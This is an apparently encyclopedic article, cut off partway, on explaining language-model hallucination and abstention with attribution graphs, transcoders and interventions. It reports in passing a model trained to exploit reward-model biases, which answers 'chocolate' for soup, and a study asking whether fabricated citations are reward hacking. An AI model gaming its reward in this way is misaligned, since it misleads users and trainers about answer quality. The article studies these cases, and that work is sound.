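# Attribution-graph explanations of hallucinated and fabricated answers in language models

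## Hallucination, fabrication and declining to answer

A hallucination is a confident output of a language model that is false or unsupported. For example, a chatbot asked for a stranger's birthday, or for three papers on a narrow topic, may return something specific, fluent and wrong. Researchers have mostly studied hallucination by counting errors, but some now also try to explain individual cases using attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the internal steps by which a model turned one prompt into one output. The best-known attempt is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the company's small production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Roughly, they propose that the model declines to answer by default, and that it can hallucinate when a familiar name switches this default off. To judge that proposal, a reader needs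 to know how these models produce text, what their developers train them to do, and how many different errors are called hallucinations.

### How a model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each pass adds one token and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If an answer begins "One notable paper is", every later pass continues from a sentence that already implies that such a paper exists.

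Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two main parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions, so the last position in "Which sport does Michael Jordan play?" can receive information from "Jordan" and "sport". The MLP then processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

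Each part takes the vector as input and adds its result to it rather than replacing it. Researchers call the running sum at each position, from the first layer to the last, the residual stream. Early layers influence later ones through it. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final position into probabilities for the next token. Because the contributions add up, one component can raise the probability of "Basketball" while another raises the probability of "I", as in "I apologize". Researchers can therefore ask which components made an answer more likely and which made it less likely.

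### Base model and assistant

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that responds to requests, partly by fine-tuning it on example conversations and on ratings of answers.

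Lindsey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a name that sounds made up. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the game. Such a sentence nearly always ends in a sport, so naming one is a good prediction even when nothing indicates which. When the researchers instead asked, in a conversation format, "Which sport does Michael Batkin play? Answer in one word.", Haiku apologised and replied that it could not "find a definitive record of a sports figure named Michael Batkin".

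That reply is an abstention, meaning the model declines to answer because it lacks the knowledge. This differs from refusing a harmful request, although both may begin with the same apology.

Lindsey and colleagues describe Haiku in the "Pickleball" case as operating as a base model, by which they mean the same finished model without the conversational formatting. The pair therefore compares one set of weights under two prompts, which also differ in wording. It shows that the abstention depends on the setting. It cannot establish on its own that fine-tuning produced the abstention, though that is a reasonable inference from how Anthropic trains the assistant.

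Comparing real base models with their fine-tuned descendants gives less clear-cut results. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters. He estimated how often an answer contained at least one source that did not exist or did not support the claim. For base models, the rate was 9.0% on the plain question and 0.8% when the prompt asked for citations. For post-trained models, the corresponding rates were 34.2% and 73.7%.

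Base models rarely cite anything, so they have few chances to invent a citation. This helps explain why post-training appeared to make fabrication far worse. The base version of OLMo 2, one of the families in the study, produced a citation in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished assistant. Post-training most likely teaches a model to give users what they ask for and also, sometimes, to decline. The model in the Batkin example declined, but these open models mostly supplied citations when asked for them.

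### Four errors under one name

The definition of hallucination used here covers both "false" and "unsupported" statements because researchers use the word for both. *Innovation* (2026) explains that an influential earlier theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala has no semantic notion of truth and counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could have produced it. Under that theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. Distinctions based on what exactly went wrong are more useful to anyone who has to rely on an answer.

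- The model invents an entity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied with a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", complete with a stock exchange listing. This is fabrication: a hallucination that invents something which does not exist.
- The model gives a wrong attribute of something real. DeepSeek-V3 produced three different wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday in three attempts, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, report, even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Crediting a real paper to a researcher who did not write it is the same kind of error.
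- The model garbles a real source. The work exists and the reader could find it, but the year or the journal is wrong.
- The model contradicts a document in its prompt, for example by summarising a contract and changing its end date. The literature calls a contradiction of the prompt an intrinsic hallucination, and a contradiction of the training data or the outside world an extrinsic one.

These categories can overlap. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, all three got it wrong. Each answer misstates an attribute of a real person and a real dissertation, but it also names a dissertation that nobody wrote. Citations therefore need an explicit rule. Naboulsi counts a real work cited with the wrong year or venue as real, but counts a real title with another work's authors as fabricated, because the combination identifies a work that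 does not exist. A looser or stricter rule would change every rate in his study.

The kinds also have different possible causes. A mistaken sense of recognising a name might explain a wrong birthday, but it cannot explain why DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The prompt contained all the information needed, but the model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of as letters.

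A model can also err by declining to answer. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls it an illusion when a model judges that it can answer but gets the answer wrong, and an omission when it judges that it cannot but would have been right. Omissions matter because a model could avoid every illusion by always declining, but it would then be useless.

### Why training produces confident errors

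Kalai and colleagues give the most developed explanation at the level of training. It appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in revised form in *Nature* in 2026, and it has one part for each stage of training.

Their argument about pretraining starts from a simpler task. Suppose a classifier sees a mixture, half valid statements and half random errors, and must label each one. Any language model can serve as such a classifier: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which generates text can do only so well if it classifies badly:

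$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is its error rate on the "is it valid?" task, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts. For birthdays, $|V|/|E|$ is small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration as the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to texts above the threshold. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, because scaling the model's probabilities for those texts up or down would improve its predictions as long as the gap remained.

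Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones, and the lower bound on its error rate is low. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, no pattern helps the classifier, and it can do little better than guess at random. In that case err_iiv approaches one half and the bound approaches 1, even if the training data contain no mistakes.

For arbitrary facts of this sort, the theory also gives a rate. Let sr be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With $N$ training examples, and with at least 99% probability,

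$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the probability of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, Kalai and colleagues conclude, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That round figure needs a lot of data. At a million examples the third term alone is about 0.12, which eats more than half of the 20%; at a hundred million it is below 0.02.

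The bound has two limits that matter for invented citations. First, it applies to calibrated base models, and hallucination is not inevitable in general. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Second, rarity does not explain false references well. Authors publicise their work, so a typical paper appears many times in the training data, on personal pages and in other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues concede that one would therefore expect few references to appear only once, yet references are a prominent source of hallucinations. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database does. That is plausible, but it leaves open how the network stores and retrieves titles.

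Their argument about the later stages is simpler. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess with some chance of being right then beats abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave only partial credit. The effect shows up in two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

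| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, but GPT-5-mini leads by more than 50 points if each wrong answer loses a point. The third row is the most informative because it uses the same weights as the first. When GPT-5-mini was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points but its accuracy rose by less than six, so most of its abstentions had been on questions it would have answered wrongly.

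Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$. With a three-point penalty, that threshold is 75%.

It is hard to dispute that scoring can reward guessing, but less certain that this causes any given model to guess. According to OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations but do encourage guessing. In one experiment, Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. This shows why a developer seeking higher accuracy might leave out such a safeguard, but not that any developer did so.

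*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing the effect of rewards directly. It varied the reward for "I don't know" during training and found that moderate rewards reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. It is still unclear whether rewards explain fabricated citations. Naboulsi predicted before collecting data that post-training would increase fabrication most for real but obscure sources, where rewarding bluffs should have the strongest effect, but it did not. He notes that instruction-following alone could also explain his results, and that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward.

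### Incentives and mechanisms

Even if the incentive account is entirely right, it does not explain what happened inside Haiku when it wrote "Pickleball". Kalai and colleagues stress that their analysis does not depend on transformers or on next-word prediction. It therefore applies to many systems but cannot identify which layers or neurons produced a particular answer.

A mechanistic account, by contrast, should predict what happens to a given answer when a researcher suppresses a given component, which a theorem about error rates cannot do. But finding the component does not explain why training produced it or how often it fails across millions of questions. The two accounts would conflict only if someone presented one of them as the complete explanation. Lindsey and colleagues accept both. They trace hallucination to the pretraining objective, credit fine-tuning with reducing it, and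 look for the circuits responsible for the reduction.

Each account can still constrain the other. If a model has no internal signal that separates what it can answer from what it cannot, a better scoring rule cannot help until training creates one. If the signal exists and the model answers anyway, the fault lies in how the model uses it. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on new facts. Accuracy rose in all seven, but in six, the model's own judgement of whether it could answer became a worse guide to whether it would be right. The largest drop was in Qwen2.5-3B, where the AUROC of that judgement (how well it separates questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong, with 0.5 for chance and 1.0 for perfect) fell from 0.74 to about 0.52, barely above chance.

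## How an attribution graph is built and what it can show

A mechanistic explanation needs parts that a person can name. Neurons in a model's MLP layers are a poor choice because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over several of them. To build an attribution graph, researchers therefore start by replacing the neurons with parts that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to the Haiku study, describes the procedure.

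### Replacing the neurons

The substitute is a transcoder, a second network that takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) had already used transcoders to trace circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and Anthropic's graphs follow the same core logic. A transcoder has many more units than the layer it imitates, but its training penalises activity, so only a few units respond to any given token. Each unit is a feature. One may fire on mentions of Texas, and another just before the name of a capital city.

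Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and at every later one. If $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

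The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ measures how well the current activity matches each feature. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrices $W_{dec}$ turn the active features back into a predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared difference between this prediction and the real output, plus the penalty on activity.

Features are allowed to write across layers because models tend to repeat similar features from one layer to the next. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This shortens the graph but also has a drawback.

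For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of pretraining and fine-tuning data. An average of 235 features were active at each token. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by that measure the features failed to reproduce about a fifth of what the MLP layers did. Ameisen and colleagues also studied a small 18-layer research model, where a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%. They ran several of their numerical checks on this smaller model rather than Haiku.

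### Fitting the copy to one prompt

The replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of all the MLP outputs. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts. The set excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted correctly with more than 80% confidence. Matching on half is respectable for such a drastic substitution, but not good enough to explain a particular answer. Small errors in early layers feed into later ones and grow.

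The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activity. Wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output, they add the difference as a constant, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors in the model's normalisation steps.

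On that prompt, the local replacement model produces exactly the same output as the original. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models reach the output by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. Each new prompt needs its own error nodes, attention patterns and graph.

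### Calculating the edges

After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effective weight between source and target on this prompt. The weight adds up every direct route between them:

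$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

The source's decoder vector specifies what it writes at layer $\ell$. The matrix $J$ describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention carry that signal to the target's layer and position, and the target's encoder vector determines how strongly the signal affects the target. Besides features, the graph has error nodes and nodes for the prompt's tokens and candidate output tokens. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold.

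An invented example shows the arithmetic. Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin", and suppose the graph has these edges:

| Edge (invented numbers) | Source activation | Effective weight | Edge value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" → "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "state" → "Texas" | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| error node → "Texas" | – | – | 0.3 |
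| "Texas" → "say Austin" | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" → "say Austin" | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| "Dallas" → "say Austin" | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The edges into "Texas" sum to 2.5. If the feature's threshold is 1.0, it activates at 2.5, and that value is the source activation for its outgoing edge. "Say Austin" receives a total of 3.6, including 2.0 through "Texas" and 0.4 directly from "Dallas".

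Suppose a researcher removes "Dallas". The input to "Texas" drops to 0.5, below the threshold, so "Texas" turns off and "say Austin" receives only the 1.2 from "say a capital". Without the threshold, it would have received 1.6. The edges are exact for the original prompt, but a large enough change can switch features on or off, which makes the edges less accurate for predicting its effect.

The real graph has much the same shape. Lindsey and colleagues found one path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and another from "capital" through "say a capital". They also found direct links from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features. The model apparently works out the state and uses a shortcut at the same time.

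### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and discards the weakest. It first takes the size of each edge, ignoring whether the edge promotes or suppresses its target, and converts it to a share of the target's total input. If $M$ is the matrix of these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

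$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

In the invented example, "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", which supplies 56% of the input to "say Austin". Multiplying these and adding the 11% from the direct link gives "Dallas" an influence of 56% on "say Austin". The error node has 7% and "state" has 4%, so "state" would be removed first.

Default pruning removes about nine in ten nodes and leaves roughly one edge in 500. On one acronym prompt, it left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70. This score is higher when more of the input to important nodes comes from features that remain in the graph. A looser setting kept 236 nodes and scored 0.87. There is no correct setting, and Ameisen and colleagues chose theirs by hand to get graphs that a person could read without losing the important paths.

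People then label features by hand, based on the texts on which they fire and the tokens they promote, and merge features with similar roles into "supernodes". For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated these features as one node because only the word's first letter matters here. They also tried grouping features automatically, but no method covered everything they needed.

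Wishful thinking can influence such choices, so Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. However, the diagrams in their paper are hand-made summaries of pruned graphs, and those graphs describe an approximate copy of Haiku.

### What an intervention proves

Researchers test a graph's predictions by changing features in the original model and observing the effects. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features in Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

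Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others because of a technique called constrained patching. A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so the researchers must choose a range of layers in which to change it. They calculate the altered MLP outputs for that range once and hold them fixed, so only later layers can respond to the change. They also freeze the attention patterns. This avoids counting a feature's effect twice, but it also makes some confirmations trivial.

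Suppose the graph shows feature A exciting feature B, B exciting C, and C promoting the token X. If a researcher inhibits A, a fall in B is "nearly forced", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights from which the edge was calculated. The fall is guaranteed if B lies within the patched range. Changes in C and X are the real test, so Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as their most important evidence. The appearance of "Sacramento" is therefore much stronger evidence than the weakening of "Texas", which shows little. "Sacramento" is a specific new answer, and it is hard to see why it would appear unless the swapped features represented the state.

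Even a changed output can mislead about how much a feature mattered. The researchers often had to push features to a negative multiple of their normal value to get a visible effect, and they usually chose the layer range where the effect was largest. On the acronym prompt, reversing the feature for "say a word with A in second place" had little effect, but pushing it to minus five times its normal value changed the output.

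Lindsey and colleagues give an example of this problem in a model that had learned to cater to known biases of reward models (the automated judges that score answers in training). Asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the features for those biases changed the answer to "vegetables", but the pathway through these features was weak in the graph, and most of the support for "chocolate" came from ordinary cooking features. The intervention showed that the bias features could change the answer, but not that they were its main cause.

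Sometimes suppressing a feature doesn't produce the predicted output. Haiku computes 36+59 partly through features for the final digits. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 produced 98, as if the model were adding 9 and 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for the final 9 should have produced 92, but the model answered 91.

In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues also removed every feature in turn and compared the effect on other features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, but some of that agreement is built in because they used constrained patching here too. In a harder test, they compared how a disturbance spreads through the original model and through the local replacement model. One layer later, the two changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction),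 but the discrepancy grew considerably with every further layer. A link between neighbouring steps is therefore more reliable than a long chain, unless someone has tested the far end of the chain.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. For the rest, they mostly could not get a satisfactory description out of the graphs. Nobody has shown that those graphs were wrong, so the figure is not an accuracy rate. The published cases all come from the successful quarter, and the researchers call them existence proofs that a mechanism operates in at least these contexts. They also describe the sample as biased by what their tools can detect.

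This matters for hallucination because the failures are unlikely to be random. If some wrong answers come from activity that the transcoder captures badly, those answers will be missing from the explained cases, however common they are.

### What the graph leaves out

Error nodes are the most visible gap in an attribution graph. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one stops there. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. One reason for such gaps is that even 30 million features are too few to cover every concept the model may have learned. The obscure people and papers one would want to use in studying fabrication seem especially likely to lack features of their own.

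*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) shows that the damage can be local. Friedman and Song edited single facts in the open model Gemma-2-2B, such as changing the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, and computed new graphs with the transcoder from before the edit. They tracked the replacement score, which is roughly the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and barely changed on prompts about related facts. Editing a model is an artificial way to break a transcoder, but good average scores evidently do not guarantee a good score on the fact under study.

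The default graph also contains only active features, so it leaves out features that others have kept inactive, and sometimes those are the important ones. In the proposed hallucination mechanism, recognizing a name suppresses the features behind "I can't answer", and an ordinary graph of the wrong answer would not point to them. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan and the made-up Michael Batkin and looking at features active in either one. This works well when the researcher already has a suspicion to test, but it is less suited to revealing mechanisms that nobody had guessed, which was part of the method's appeal.

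Another problem is feature splitting, where several narrow features represent what looks like one concept. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a single "say during" feature, but no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders made the features narrower still. Splitting is one reason supernodes are necessary, and it makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism. Feature labels can also be wrong. In the arithmetic study, researchers looking only at sample texts thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could catch the error because they could test every two-digit sum, but the same check isn't possible for unfamiliar names because nobody can list every prompt about one.

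### Explaining attention

Because the researchers freeze attention, the original graphs can show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph correctly traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the interesting part, which is how the model found that word. Similarly, when Haiku picked option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B but omitted the step where the model identified 1945 as correct.

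Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in much of this. An attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, scores every earlier position by combining its activity with the activity at the current position. Since both can be written as sums of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j \left(v_i^{T} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

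Here $a_i$ and $b_j$ are feature activations at the current and the earlier position, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions, and $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing them. In the "Aunt Sally" case, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped those heads from detecting the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", the model stopped copying and gave generic aunt names. In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option. The researchers could not trace how those features arose because error nodes blocked the path.

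To make this improvement, Kamath and colleagues had to replace transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which break up the residual stream itself into features at every layer. When transcoder features are many layers apart, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially, so they could not work out which heads carried an edge. With sparse autoencoders, each edge crosses only one layer of heads. The drawback is that edges through the MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may apply even more narrowly to the one prompt. The method also does not automatically show why a head ignored other positions, even though more attention to one position means less to the others.

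Another approach, described in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), identifies small sets of directions that drive attention scores in open Llama and Qwen models. Labels for attention heads need the same caution as labels for features. A head's behaviour across a wide range of text can look quite different from its behaviour on a specific dataset, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability journal, which introduced a viewer for heads called HeadVis.

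### Reaching the same output by other steps

The most serious concern is mechanistic unfaithfulness. A replacement model can have small errors, readable features and the same output as the original model, yet compute that output through a different mechanism.

Olah (2025) studies a very small example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he calls preliminary. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in a list. A transcoder trained on varied lists learned the correct method. Olah then made one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder memorised it, developing a single feature that detected the list and produced its whole answer, although the original layer has no such special case. This happened because training penalises feature activity, and using one feature incurs a smaller penalty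 than using three.

Training can also push cross-layer transcoders to misrepresent the steps a model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates this with a hand-built model that checks whether exactly one of inputs $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true. The model's first layer handles the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the answer for all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer and wrote the final answer from there. The original model, however, cannot produce the answer if its second-layer neuron is removed. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered the true two steps.

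This happens because training penalizes feature activity in a way that favors skipping the middle steps. When one active feature writes to $N$ layers, the relevant part of the penalty grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{N}$, whereas using $N$ separate features would increase it by a factor of about $N$.

It is harder to establish whether this happens in real language models, since nobody knows their true steps. The researchers looked at how Gemma-2-2B completes a passage of a common software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The graph from per-layer transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no such features and suggested that the model had memorised the passage. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on a licence that the researchers had made up. So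 the features do affect the model's output, which the cross-layer graph missed. The cross-layer account of the memorised passage may still be right, and the per-layer graph may have overcomplicated it.

Readers raised some reasonable objections. One wanted to see the toy transcoder fail on inputs outside the original 16, because unfaithfulness matters when it leads to wrong predictions. Another thought the licence case might show only that this transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers replied that this was their point, because the training objective favours omitting features in the middle layers. One proposed fix, penalising a feature separately for each layer it writes to, made little difference in an informal trial on Qwen 3. Olah had some success in his toy case by also training the transcoder to match how the original layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This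 removed the memorised feature.

Both failures make a model look more like a lookup table than it is. Given this bias, the "Texas" step is unlikely to be an artifact of the tool, especially since swapping in California changed the answer to Sacramento. Direct edges are more doubtful. If a graph links a person's name directly to a feature for answering or declining, the original model may have computed intermediate steps that the transcoder skipped.

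### Open tools and re-implementations

Anyone can now make attribution graphs of small open models. Participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme, together with Decode Research, led the development of a free library for this (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). The library, available on PyPI as *circuit-tracer*, calculates a graph, displays it in a browser and lets users test it by setting features to chosen values. It first supported Gemma-2-2B and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and later Qwen3-4B. The website Neuronpedia offers the same analysis without installation.

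EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and the company Goodfire built its own version for *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which studies how GPT-2 handles "greater than" comparisons. A review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several laboratories reports that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings, along with the uninterpretable parts. In many cases, there were too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. The review also warns that a graph is an "execution trace", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not its general method for adding. Other researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry, whereas the graphs break this structure into a table of separate cases.

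The same review found that cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 generally gave better replacement scores than per-layer ones, though not dramatically so. When the researchers fine-tuned a transcoder to match the original model's output probabilities, the match improved but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705, so imitating a model's output more closely does not necessarily make its graph more complete.

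The computing required has been the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that was used to train a cross-layer transcoder with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Its graphs still freeze attention. Draye and colleagues point out that companies such as Anthropic keep their training systems private. Haiku's weights are not public either, so outside researchers can test the method on other models but cannot train a different kind of transcoder on Haiku to see whether the same steps appear.

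## The default "can't answer" pathway and the features that suppress it

Lindsey and colleagues based their account of abstention on the question about Michael Batkin and the same question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, to which Haiku replied "Basketball". The graphs suggest that features promoting declining to answer are active from the start, and that recognising the name turns them off.

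### Why Haiku declines on Batkin

The Batkin graph explains a single token, the "I" that begins "I apologize". The pathway that promotes the apology outweighs another in which features related to sports excite features that promote naming a sport.

The second pathway runs through a group of "can't answer" features. Lindsey and colleagues chose this label from the texts on which the features fire, where the assistant questions the premise of a request or states that it lacks the information to respond. Two kinds of features excite them:

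- Assistant-format features fire on almost any text laid out as a conversation between a human and an assistant.
- Unknown-name features take input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names.

The "can't answer" features receive input from the conversational format, which every chat has, and from tokens that any name would supply. Neither input requires any sign that Batkin is obscure. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the features are active by default on any such prompt.

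That conclusion is slightly stronger than the graph supports. Assistant-format features promote the "can't answer" features on this prompt, and since they are active on nearly all chats, they probably have this effect on nearly all of them. But two prompts about sport aren't enough to establish whether the effect is strong enough on its own to activate the "can't answer" features, for example when a user asks for a poem.

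The label "unknown-name features" partly depends on the account it helps to support. The features fire consistently on surnames, so someone looking only at sample texts might have called them "surname" features. Lindsey and colleagues inferred the "unknown" part from the features' role in the circuit.

### What changes for Jordan

An ordinary attribution graph for the answer "Basketball" would omit the suppressed "can't answer" features, so the researchers traced the inputs to those features directly. They found that two groups of features suppress them. One group is specific to Michael Jordan, and the other consists of known-entity and known-answer features, which fire when someone asks the assistant about things it probably knows. The Jordan features excite this second group, which also suppresses the unknown-name features.

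The measured activity matches this description. On the Jordan prompt, the unknown-name features were at 4% of their level on the Batkin prompt, and the "can't answer" features were at 10%. The known-answer features were still active on the Batkin prompt, at 28% of their Jordan level, so the two prompts differ in degree.

An invented example shows how such a gate could work. Let $K$ be the activity of the known-answer features, $U$ that of the unknown-name features and $C$ that of the "can't answer" features. Suppose a name supplies 3 units of input to $U$, the conversational format supplies 2 units to $C$, and every other weight is 1 or −1:

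$$U = \max(0,\; 3 - K), \qquad C = \max(0,\; 2 + U - K)$$

| Invented numbers | Batkin | Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer activity, $K$ | 1 | 4 |
| Unknown-name activity, $U$ | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 4 = −1, so 0 |
| "Can't answer" activity, $C$ | 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2, so 0 |

With $C$ at 3, the apology beats the sport features. With $C$ at 0, nothing opposes "Basketball".

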